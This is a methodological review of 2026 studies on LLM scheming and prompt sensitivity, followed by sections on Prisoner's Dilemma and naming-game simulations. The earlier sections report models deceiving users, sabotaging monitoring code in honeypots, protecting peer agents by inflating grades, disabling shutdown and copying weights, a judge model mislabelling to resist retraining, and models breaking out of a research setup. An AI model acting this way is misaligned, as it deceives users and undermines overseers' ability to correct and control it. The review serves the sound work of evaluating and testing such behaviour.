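A count of zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The models said they suspected a test in at most 2% of runs, but unvoiced suspicion could also keep rates down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report with Anthropic co-authors, cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7% after its internal representations of being tested were suppressed. Hopman and colleagues also point out that a sufficiently capable schemer would probably see that the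 opportunities in their tests were not worth the risk of getting caught.

They then added short passages to the system prompt that encouraged agency and determination. Agents could respond by working harder without scheming, because every task could be completed honestly. Passages from earlier safety tests, written to provoke misbehaviour, raised Gemini 3 Pro's scheming rate on the budget task from 3% to 91%. Grok 4 was the only model that schemed in all four settings with these passages, at rates of 3% to 20%.

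Passages with a similar tone from commercial products, including the coding tools Cursor and Codex, mostly left the rates near the baseline. But one from the Comet browser raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59% on the budget task, and the model cited the passage in its reasoning to justify the deception. The researchers had moved the passage into another agent with a different job and a threat of deletion, so the result shows that ordinary product language can have this effect in the wrong setting, not that Comet itself schemes.

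The passage and the threat of deletion each gave 3% alone, and the two together gave 59%. A team that had varied only one of them, with the other always present, could have attributed nearly the whole effect to the one it varied.

### One tool more or less

Hopman and colleagues ran further experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and the Comet passage, because changes in a behaviour are hard to measure when it rarely occurs. When they removed the agent's file-editing tool, the rate of scheming fell from 59% to 7%, but when they removed all the tools, it was 63%. A lack of tools to scheme with therefore cannot explain the fall, since the agent still found a way to deceive the user when it had none. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, by contrast, schemed less when they had tools.

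According to the paper's abstract, removing one tool lowered the rate from 59% to 3%, but the authors' summary gives the lower figure as 7%, and neither explains the difference. One of the figures may be a mistake, since 3% is also the result for removing the threat of deletion, or they may come from separate batches of runs. The discrepancy matters little for the conclusion, because 3 and 7 in 100 runs are too close to distinguish and both are far below 59.

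Regression to the mean, which the first section described, can't be the main explanation for this fall, even though the combination was chosen for follow-up because its result was striking. The first batch had 59 cases in 100 runs, so the true rate was very probably between 49% and 68%. Luck in that batch could account for a fall of a few points, but the observed fall was more than 50 points.

Changes to the environment had mixed effects. The rate fell to 7% when the agent's analysis was only one input among many, and to 1% when all three incentives were low. A strategic agent would behave this way, since it would have less to gain or lose. But a strategic agent would also be more careful when someone is going to check its work, and telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later often raised the rate, by up to 25%. The agent's written reasoning suggested that the remark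 had drawn its attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first.

Hopman and colleagues conclude that associations in the prompt drive the behaviour more than coherent strategy does. That is the best reading of the oversight result. The result for stakes is harder to interpret, because the sentence about deletion supplies both a motive and a cue, and removing it removes both. A prompt that mentioned the deletion of some unrelated system would preserve the cue without the motive. (The section on auditing explains how to estimate several such effects at once.)

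### The same labels, different words

*Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, a small follow-up from May 2026, tested prompt additions with two base prompts. It ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 76 questions from an existing benchmark, repeating each question ten times per condition. With the benchmark's own base prompt, the additions lowered the share of misaligned responses from 78% to 55%. With a prompt from Hopman and colleagues, in which the model is an executive assistant named Compass, they raised it from 40% to 50%. Under each base prompt, the change was in the same direction for all six categories of behaviour.

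The write-up describes the additions as the same in both cases, but its appendix shows that they share only their labels, "agency" and "long-term". The version for the benchmark prompt ordered the model to obey every command, avoid ethical considerations and achieve its goal at all costs. The version for Compass asked it to analyse its situation before choosing a plan and to achieve its task in the long term. The reversal could therefore come from the base prompt, the added text or both. The author would need to test each text under each base prompt to find out.

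The first version reads like a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety training, and a model that recognises a jailbreak may become more cautious. The data only partly support this explanation. Where a judge model found that Gemini had recognised a jailbreak, the additions cut misaligned responses from 89% to 18%. But the judge found such recognition in only about a tenth of responses, with or without the additions, and nearly three-quarters of the overall fall in misaligned responses came from the other cases.

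The figures on awareness are weaker still, partly because the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. It found signs of evaluation awareness in at most about 1% of responses under the benchmark prompt and in 42% to 65% under Compass. The Compass prompt also gives the model a private scratchpad, so some of the gap may come from having a place to write suspicions down. The write-up doesn't name the grader of the misaligned responses, and it still has "TODO" notes in place of a discussion of earlier work. Because the study covers only one model and 76 questions, its estimate of an addition's effect is unreliable, but its results are still a good reason to test additions under more than one base prompt.

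### Google DeepMind's tests in its own codebases

Google DeepMind published two sets of tests on 28 May 2026. The first, *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), used an AI auditor to simulate 17 deployments in which a coding or research agent had an incentive to commit sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. The team's post on both papers, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, adds that the rate rose to as much as 8% when the auditor was told to provoke misbehaviour.

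The post also explains that the team wanted a neutral auditor because Petri, an existing tool, could push an agent quite openly towards misconduct and sometimes began the agent's reply with misaligned reasoning. If a model continues that reasoning, the result shows that it can be led, but not what it would do unprompted.

To find the causes of failures, a second AI agent rebuilt an episode in a fixed environment, checked that the behaviour recurred, and then removed parts of the prompt. In a budget scenario much like that of Hopman and colleagues, removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing the descriptions of the agent as "a powerful agentic AI" and its environment as sandboxed also reduced sabotage. The Compass prompt contains both descriptions, so even a baseline prompt may include unintended nudges. Lindner and colleagues report that more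 realistic environments and fewer nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

In the other set of tests, described in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in the codebases that Google uses for its own alignment research, largely avoiding invented scenarios. In computer security, a honeypot is a system set up to attract attackers. Here the lure was the work itself, because some of the code is used to monitor models like Gemini, and only a misaligned model would have a reason to weaken it.

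No Gemini model schemed without added prompts. Of ten added prompts that encouraged agency but gave the model no hidden goal, two led to scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Both were written to make the model more aware of its situation. Models schemed more readily when a prompt also gave them a secret goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models.

A result of zero means little if the test cannot detect scheming. The team therefore used Gemini 3.1 Pro with goal and agency prompts as a positive control, and it schemed more often on every test than in the baseline settings. The tests can evidently detect scheming by a model that has just received its goal from a prompt. It is less certain that they would detect it in a model that had acquired a goal in training and learned to be careful about it.

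*AutoHoney*, a related study, placed honeypots in four production codebases and gave several models goals through prompts or planted documents. The presence of a goal, the severity of the threat and the scope of the task all predicted scheming well, while urgency had little effect. The content of the goal mattered less than its presence, and even the goal of promoting mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming. Scheming for a planted goal therefore shouldn't be read as a sign that the model is deeply attached to it, even when the goal sounds sinister.

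In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, a reader asked whether the codebase tests were as realistic as they seemed. The UK's AI Security Institute had found much more evaluation awareness in similar tests by showing a model two transcripts and asking which was the test. The DeepMind team answered that this method gives an upper bound on evaluation awareness, because the model learns from the question that one of the transcripts is a test.

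Another reader asked how much of the *Gram* result came from particular trigger phrases. One of the team replied that a model too sensitive to such phrases effectively has a misalignment problem, because people will never avoid them all. That is a fair point about risk, since a jump from 3% to 59% caused by one passage is a serious defect in any product whose prompts change from week to week. But the jump is weak evidence of a lasting hidden goal, and the same researcher thought trigger phrases worth studying because they help distinguish persistent drives from sporadic failures.

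### OpenAI's change of harness

The 100-fold fall in the tendency to compromise systems, mentioned in the first section, comes from a single sentence in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which states that the propensity "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt.

The post doesn't give the rates or numbers of runs behind the comparison. A fall from 50% to 0.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both 100-fold, but they describe very different models, and the second would take tens of thousands of runs to establish. The word "can" also makes it unclear whether the figure is typical or the largest that OpenAI observed.

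In July, OpenAI's models broke out while running in the research setup and reached other organisations' systems, so the higher figure from that setup does not simply exaggerate the danger. OpenAI mentions the comparison while explaining that it had not extended its product safeguards to all internal evaluations. A company that runs its strongest models internally without those safeguards is also deploying them in the research setup, and the higher figure is the relevant one for that use.

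### Models that protect other models

So far, models have mostly schemed only when the prompt encouraged it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports a behaviour that apparently needed no such encouragement. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz placed eight models in scenarios at a fictional company. Each model had a task, such as grading another agent's work or clearing files from a server, that would lead to the other agent's shutdown or the loss of its weights if done faithfully. Nobody asked the model to protect the other agent, which a record of earlier trust games showed as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative.

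All eight models protected another agent in some runs, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown setting or copying the other agent's weights elsewhere. Rates reached 99%. The behaviour was stronger towards cooperative agents but also occurred with uncooperative ones. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the assigned task.

Song's statement needs a qualification. The supplement to the team's next paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, includes the default prompts, which all ended with the same passage. It told the agent that it should keep working until it had no further actions to take, could not ask for clarification, and did not need permission to complete the task. The team added the passage to improve tool use, but calls it "agency-eliciting" in the supplement. The passage stresses persistence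 more than the importance of any goal, so Song's statement may be accurate in a narrow sense.

Eagerness to finish the task is a poor explanation for why models protect other agents. In the shutdown experiments, a model had to keep running to finish its work, which gave it a reason to resist shutdown. In the peer-preservation experiments, completing the task shuts down the other agent, so a model more eager to finish should protect that agent less. Misunderstanding also looks unlikely, at least for one model. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, used a judge model to classify Kimi K2.5's reasoning in the runs where it misbehaved. The judge found that in 99% of those runs, Kimi had noticed the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead.

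It is still unclear why the relationship mattered. The system prompt told the agent to read its memory, which held only its history with the other agent and a trust score. A model that assumes everything in a prompt is relevant may take the score as a hint about what to do, much as Gemini got an idea from the remark about reading the spreadsheet later. This would explain why the model protected a more trusted agent more strongly just as well as loyalty would.

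The instructions were also open to interpretation. In one scenario, a maintenance notice stated that all essential files must move to a new server, but then limited the move to files updated in 2025 or later. The other agent's weights dated from 2024, so a model that considered them essential had to reconcile the two instructions. In another scenario, the notice called for files to be deleted but did not forbid copying them. Grade inflation is harder to attribute to ambiguous instructions, and for that measure the researchers subtracted the rate of inflation in a version with no shutdown policy.

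The follow-up includes controls for several of these explanations. One omits the passage about persistence, another replaces the trust games with a record of casual conversation, and others state explicitly what the agent must not do. The paper's full title describes models as resisting "in defiance of user instructions". A particularly useful control replaces the weights with a customer database that the company says it no longer needs. If agents rescue the database as often as the weights, they are protecting valuable files, and the other agent has little influence on their behavior.

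The replication tested loyalty more directly by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job. Across four models, it found no significant difference between the AI and human conditions. With 50 runs per condition and rates near one half, the margin of error on such a difference is about 20 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate preference for either. (The write-up gives the sample size as 50 in the text and 100 in a table.) Still, the result counts against the idea that AI systems are especially loyal to each other. It is also consistent with a general reluctance to harm a colleague.

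The replication confirmed the direction of the original effect in most scenarios, but not always its size. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the published values, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got results different from its published ones when it reran Gemini 3 Flash in its own unchanged harness, which suggests that the provider had changed something. More reasoning effort increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

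A smaller problem was that Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, read its memory in only about 46% of runs. In the others, it had no information about the agent it was supposed to be loyal to, so the relationship was missing from the experiment. Adding a one-sentence reminder raised the rate to 99%.

Potter's team also ran the file scenarios in two production harnesses, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode, with 100 runs per scenario. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. This rules out the researchers' custom tools as the cause, but the prompt could still be responsible because the team kept part of the passage about persistence. The user said they were leaving, and told the agent not to ask questions and that it needed no permission. The team used only the most trusted agent in these tests, and the harnesses placed its record directly in the model's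 context.

"Production harness" therefore meant different things in the two studies. The behaviour nearly vanished when OpenAI used a product's harness and system prompt, but it persisted when Potter's team ran its own scenario and prompts in a product's harness. The two results don't conflict, and together they suggest that a commercial harness alone does little to prevent the behaviour.

Writing about the study in Berkeley RDI's newsletter *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the team says "peer-preservation" is only a label for observed behaviour and makes no claim of genuine intent. The finding holds up well on that modest reading, and it matters to any company that has agents grade each other's work.

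### Scenarios that researchers find by search

Lynch and colleagues describe openly how they searched for misconduct. They thought of situations in which an agent could do harm, ran them with Petri, read the transcripts and revised the scenarios until they found clear failures. Then they ran the finished scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models and had a judge model classify the outcomes.

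Fresh runs correct for one problem, which is that the transcript that caught the researchers' attention may have been a fluke. They do not correct for the fit between the scenario and the model that the researchers used to develop it. Let r_m(s) be the rate at which model m misbehaves in scenario s. A search against model A selects

s* = the scenario, among those tried, with the largest r_A(s)

and the study then compares r_A(s*) with r_B(s*). Suppose each model misbehaves in half of its runs in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, but the bad scenario is a different one for each. Averaged over all ten, both have a rate of 5%. A search against A reports 50% for A and 0% for B, and a search against B reports the reverse. More runs would only make the misleading figures more precise.

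Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. The search turned out differently in three of their scenarios.

| Scenario | Main models used in development | Selected results, 20 runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly altering a training run | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11, Opus 4.5 0 |
| Tampering with company records to hide a payment | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 20, Grok 4.3 19, Opus 4.5 2 |
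| Leaking confidential safety results | Opus 4.5 at first, then Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1, Opus 4.5 0 |

The high figure in the first row is for Gemini, which the researchers had used to develop the scenario, so it is weak evidence of how Gemini compares with its competitors. The second row is more informative. The search in that experiment favoured finding failures in Opus 4.5, yet models that had played little part in it tampered far more often. Such a search can make a model it did not target look safer than it is, but it does not easily explain a high rate in that model.

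For the scenario in the third row, the report's most detailed transcript comes from an earlier version and shows Opus 4.5 guiding a hesitant employee towards disclosing the results. Opus 4.5 scored zero in the 20 later runs, but the judge counted only cases in which the model itself sent confidential material out, not cases in which it steered a person to do so. The researchers had also revised the scenario before those runs, and earlier versions with a more active human intermediary had produced more disclosure from the same model.

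Comparing one model with itself under different prompts avoids much of the trouble. Lynch and colleagues did this with judge models, which read transcripts where a model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds and labeled whether it had complied. The correct label was always "no". The researchers varied one sentence of the prompt to name either "no" or "yes" as the label that would help train future models out of such refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when the sentence named "no" and in 3.3% when it named "yes".

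The researchers chose the 18 transcripts because they involved values that Claude models tend to defend, so the much lower error rates of other companies' models may reflect the choice of material. That choice cannot explain why Opus 4.8 changed its answers when a single sentence changed. The size of the effect also depended on the token limit per call. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the measured error rate under the first sentence was 50.0%, because some calls ended while the judge was still deliberating and had not yet given its wrong label. The rate rose to 74.4% with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

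## Cooperation and convention games that depend on prompt format

The additions to the scheming prompts gave agents new instructions, such as to be determined or to think long-term. Experiments with two simple games show that a prompt's layout, or whether it addresses the model as "you", can also decide a result. These choices seem to give an agent very little information, and many researchers make them by habit. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had almost always cooperated mostly defected once a paragraph in their prompt became a bulleted list. In a naming game, groups that had settled sometimes on one name and sometimes on another chose the same name every time once the prompt addressed each model as a player.

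### One persona in three layouts

In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In any single round, a player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other player does. But over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate get 30 points each, while two who always defect get 10 each.

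Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two copies of a model play ten rounds against each other, with 30 runs per condition. Both copies received the same persona, a strategic participant who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play, adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage and stays competitive. The "plain" version of the persona is a short paragraph, the "descriptive" version a list of four bullet points, and the "tabular" version a table with four labelled rows.

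GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when given the descriptive persona than when given the plain one. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study published in October, reports a drop of 75.2 percentage points, from 98.2% to 23.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62 to 88 percentage points. Each agent's payoff also fell by about 1.5 points per round.

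The wording of the personas differs slightly, in that the paragraph mentions staying competitive only in its closing words, while the list gives it a separate line. This difference can't be the main explanation for GPT-5.2's results, because the table repeats the list's four phrases word for word and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 97% of moves with the table. However, the table labels one phrase as the goal and the others as focus, strategy and style, which may make the more aggressive phrases seem secondary. The wording may matter more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the list and the table reduced its cooperation equally.

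The October study reports these percentage-point changes in cooperation when two copies of a model play each other. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Model | Paragraph to list | Paragraph to table | Standard to moral wording | Largest effect of memory format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | (−1.2) | +19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | (+0.8) | (2.7) |
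| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | (−9.0) | (13.8) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | +2.2 | (1.0) |

The harness recorded a defection if it could not parse a reply after one retry, so a layout that led to more unreadable replies would make agents seem less cooperative. This rule is unlikely to account for 75 points, since every condition asked for the same simple output format. Ye and colleagues logged whether each reply was valid and published their data, so readers can check whether the rule affected the results.

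### Moral wording and memory format

In another test, Ye and colleagues kept the plain persona and changed the description of the game. The standard version names the Prisoner's Dilemma and calls the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moral version leaves out the game's name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting them for personal gain. It raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 points. A third version also leaves out the name but describes the choice in terms of risk. It raised cooperation by only 4.7 points, which is within noise, so the missing name alone probably does not explain the moral version's effect.

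In May, Ye and colleagues reported that the most consistent pattern in this test was more cooperation under moral wording. The October figures support this clearly only for GPT-5.2. Cooperation rose slightly for DeepSeek and negligibly for Claude, while the estimate for Gemini was a decrease.

Since moral wording raised cooperation by 19.3 points, GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in at most about 81% of moves under the standard wording. In the layout test, the plain persona's cooperation rate was 98.2%, with the same persona and the same payoffs. The two prompts printed in the October paper differ in small ways. The layout test's prompt says that the opponent is another model with the same prompt framing, which gives an agent a reason to expect cooperation in return. The standard wording in the framing test lacks that sentence and tells the agent to maximise its total points. Whatever the cause,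 two versions of what looks like the same condition differ by at least 17 points, almost as much as moral wording adds.

Memory format mattered less. Ye and colleagues presented the history of earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference between any two formats was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 13.8 points for Gemini. With 30 runs, Gemini's difference could not be distinguished from noise, so the test doesn't establish that format has a small effect on Gemini. All four formats gave agents the same history, so the test doesn't cover agents that forget some of it.

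### Amplification between agents

A small change in one agent's behaviour can grow when other agents react to it. One unprovoked defection may lead to retaliation and then more defection. To measure this, Ye and colleagues also ran each model against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

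Let Δ₁ to Δ₄ be the changes in cooperation that a new format causes against the four programs, and Δ_LLM the change when two copies of the model play each other. Then

S_fixed = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄|) / 4

S_LLM = |Δ_LLM|

A = S_LLM − S_fixed

The format matters more when models play each other if A is positive (amplification) and less if A is negative (attenuation). Suppose a new format changes an agent's cooperation by −50, −30, +10 and −10 points against the four programs and by −60 points against a copy of itself. The average size of the four changes is 25 points, so A is 60 − 25 = 35 points. Ignoring the signs keeps the +10 from cancelling part of the other changes, but it also keeps random errors from cancelling.

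According to the October abstract, interaction can strengthen or weaken the effect of a format, depending on the model and the format change. For GPT-5.2, when the format changes from paragraph to list, S_fixed is 27.1 points and S_LLM is 75.2, so A is 48.1 points, with a confidence interval of 33 to 62. Some values of A differ by 0.1 from S_LLM minus S_fixed because of rounding.

| Model | List: S_fixed | List: S_LLM | List: A | Table: S_fixed | Table: S_LLM | Table: A |
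|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | +48.1 | 58.9 | 1.2 | −57.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 | 42.9 | 14.3 | −28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | +28.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 | +28.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | −8.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 | (+2.2) |

A researcher who compared only the paragraph and the list would conclude that interaction amplifies format effects in three of the four models. With the table instead of the list, interaction strongly reduces the effect in both GPT-5.2 and Claude. DeepSeek also looks less robust than its 1-point change suggested, because the list changed its cooperation by about 10 points on average when it played against the programs. The May paper's phrase "essentially no effect" applies only to games between two copies.

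The table's effect on GPT-5.2 also shows a problem with the measure. Against the program that always cooperates, an agent earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Ye and colleagues reported in May that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph, the largest possible gap. GPT-5.2 must therefore have cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph and defected in practically every round with the table, including the first, before its opponent had done anything. Yet two copies of GPT-5.2 with the table cooperated in 97% of moves.

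The agent has no history to react to in the first round, so the difference there must come mainly from the prompt. The prompt describes a program opponent as following a fixed policy unknown to the agent, and a copy as another model with the same framing. A therefore combines the effect of real interaction with the effect of the prompt's description. To separate them, researchers could give the agent the same description of its opponent in both settings.

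Ye and colleagues found a subtler version of the persona effect in a simulated social network, where 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied for 15 rounds. They gave each agent its profile either as a list or as prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of paired decisions, but the same agent to reply to or repost in only 55.1%, a figure that is somewhat lower because it counts decisions with no target as disagreements. With prose, agents interacted more with others who disagreed with them. Stance assortativity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and rises as agents interact more with those who share their views, was 0.194 lower. Here too the versions were not perfectly matched, since the list gave an agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 and the prose described it in words.

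The network results also changed between the two papers. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts at a time instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, the number of posts made no detectable difference, but how often agents were active had a clear effect. Both papers used 30 runs per setting and describe much the same setup. The May paper did not correct its significance tests for the number of comparisons, but stricter statistics cannot fully explain the change, because the estimated effect of longer feeds also shrank from 0.030 to 0.001.

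### The naming game and its reconstruction

In a naming game, agents meet in random pairs and each proposes a name. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. No points depend on the whole group agreeing, but groups of people usually end up sharing one name, so the game is a standard model of how conventions arise.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and chose from ten letters. Groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and by round 15 with three of them. More surprisingly, the groups showed a "collective bias", settling on some letters more often than on others even when agents showed no preference for any letter in their first move. If that holds generally, testing agents one at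 a time can miss a bias that appears only once they interact.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in a version of the game with two letters, M and Q. After two mismatches in which an agent had said M and then Q, it returned to M 84.8% of the time. After two mismatches in which it had said Q and then M, it returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would have returned to its first letter equally often in both cases.

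Downes and colleagues rebuilt the two-letter game with 24 agents. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. In the baseline, the model was an outside observer that predicted what "Player 1" would choose, and the harness used its prediction as the move. They then made seven variants, each with one change, and ran every version 20 times.

| Version | Share of runs settling on M | 95% confidence interval | Average rounds to converge |
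|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (model as observer) | 0.35 | 0.18–0.57 | 16.1 |
| History as sentences | 0.45 | 0.26–0.66 | 15.6 |
| History as structured data (JSON) | 0.30 | 0.15–0.52 | 17.6 |
| Oldest meeting first | 0.45 | 0.26–0.66 | 19.9 |
| Score covers the whole game | 0.35 | 0.18–0.57 | 14.9 |
| Different method of pairing agents | 0.55 | 0.34–0.74 | 19.4 |
| Random name at once after a parse failure | 0.35 | 0.18–0.57 | 15.3 |
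| Model as player | 1.00 | 0.84–1.00 | 5.3 |

When the prompt addressed the model as a player and asked what name it would choose, all 20 groups settled on M, about three times as fast as in the baseline. The other variants differed from the baseline by no more than noise, but with so few runs, the experiment could easily miss even a 20-point shift.

The rule for handling parse failures made no difference because it almost never applied. In the baseline, the harness re-prompted the model up to three times before choosing a name at random, while the variant chose at random immediately. Only 127 of about 32,000 calls failed, less than one per run on average. The choice of rule might matter a great deal with a model that often ignored the requested format.

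Downes and colleagues also tested the model outside the game, giving it seven histories and sampling 300 answers for each in every version. For both the observer and the player, these single-agent tests did not reliably predict what groups would do. With no history, the observer predicted M 68% of the time, but groups of observers settled on M in only 35% of runs. The player chose M 58.7% of the time with no history and favoured Q after two mismatches, yet every group of players settled on M.

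Downes and colleagues suggest that the baseline's reversal is probably due to chance, since 20 runs cannot distinguish a share of 0.35 from an even split. But across all seven observer versions, 56 of 140 runs (40%) settled on M, with an interval of roughly 32% to 48%. That is weak evidence of a real lean towards Q, and it is weakened further because the versions differ and reused the same 20 random seeds. It is still unexplained why the player prompt produced M every time.

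### How close the reconstruction was

The reconstruction shows how one instruction can decide a result, but it does not overturn the original study. Downes and colleagues used a higher temperature and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the original models. The original paper also states that the model acts as an external observer. The player version shows what could happen if a programmer missed that sentence and wrote the prompt in the most natural way for a game, but it is not a reasonable reading of the paper.

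The baseline may not match the original either. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, reproduce the original prompt, which asks which value Player 1 "should pick". That is a request for advice, whereas the baseline asks for a forecast. A forecaster may expect Player 1 to make mistakes, while an adviser, like a player, looks for the best move. The original paper describes the model as predicting the next action but also describes its answers as recommendations. Since changing the model's role from forecaster to player had such a large effect, the most useful missing test would be one with the model as an adviser.

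Most published simulations give a programmer less detail. In the review of 28 papers described in the first section, Downes and colleagues rated 306 details, of which 236 (77%) were undetermined. A programmer would have to guess 133 of these completely and the other 103 partly. No paper fully specified its main call to the model.

The papers described their prompts more completely than their handling of the model's outputs. Of the ratings for prompt details, 62% fell short of fully determined, compared with 96% of those for output handling. Where the item applied, 13 of 22 papers gave the fixed text of the prompt in full, but only 2 of 22 made clear the order of its parts and which belonged in the system prompt. Three of 28 papers specified the parser, and none fully specified what happened after a failed parse. The missing information about prompt layout matters because the shutdown experiments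 showed that moving an instruction between the system prompt and the user's message can change how often a model resists.

The naming-game paper is well documented by these standards, with public code and prompts, and the review still found 21 points where two programmers could make different choices. The average was 25. Papers that drew conclusions for policy scored lower on the main call than papers that explained a mechanism, at 0.72 against 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. The policy papers also tended to use more complicated simulations, and Downes and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. (The section on auditing covers the reporting checklist that came out of this review and the audit method that Ye and colleagues propose.)

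### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg had a more basic objection to the original study, which was that the models' training data probably includes research on coordination games. If a model recognises the game, it may reproduce what that research describes. A convention that seemed to emerge among a group of such models would then have come from their training data.

To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting the outcome, though many did. In the printed example, GPT-4.1 did not identify the naming game by name, but it predicted rapid convergence on a single action.

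They also argued that the simulation's code made agreement almost inevitable. In the classic naming game, when two agents match on a name, both discard every other name they know, which makes future matches on that name more likely. They found such a rule in the code and called the resulting convergence trivial.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the rule is a standard part of the game. They argue that it explains why a pair sticks with a name, but not how the many pairs using different names come to agree. The reconstruction offers some independent support. In the version that Downes and colleagues published, the groups still converged even though agents could choose either letter at every meeting and had only their last five meetings to guide them.

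The reply's argument on memorisation is that the models had misunderstood how many opponents they faced. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, they all answered one opponent. A model that believed this would keep using the first name that worked. Since different pairs first succeed with different names, a population of such models would struggle to agree on one.

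In one of the original two-letter tests, agents repeated the name 99.4% of the time after a match in their first meeting, and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. If they followed this rule perfectly, a group with 12 agents about to say M and 12 about to say Q would stay evenly split forever. Two agents with the same letter would both keep it, while an M agent and a Q agent would both switch, leaving one of each. Following the best move that the models could recite is therefore not enough to produce a consensus, which must come from the way agents respond to longer and more mixed histories.

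The reply gives three further reasons to doubt that the models followed a memorised script. A few agents that always used a different name could overturn an established convention, although a script would favour keeping it. Even without such agents, some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned a settled name for a "stronger" one. The favoured letters also differed between models, although the game's rules treat all letters the same.

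These results make it unlikely that the models memorised the outcome. They are weaker evidence against the broader objection that the models learned from human text how people coordinate. An agent that had learned to follow its recent partners would help a group reach consensus and would also give way to a persistent minority, even if it had never read about naming games. Barrie and Törnberg's questions can't settle this either, because a model may recognise a game without using that knowledge when it plays. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a newly invented game, though they admit this is difficult. They also note that economics students, too, play coordination games differently from other people.

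The dispute matters more for explaining how human conventions arise than for predicting whether a company's agents will drift towards a shared habit. The result is useful for prediction wherever the habit comes from, but explaining human conventions requires knowing whether the agents are imitating accounts of them. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a serious problem for the field. Their informal tests in early 2024 suggested that it may rule out some other experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. When asked, most models' responses attributed their choices to the existing literature.

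### Later work on naming games

The points for matching could also explain the convergence, since the prompt tells agents to maximise their score. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removed the rewards, and in an example with 24 GPT-4o agents and three labels, the group still settled on one label. So explicit payoffs are not necessary for convergence, at least with that model.

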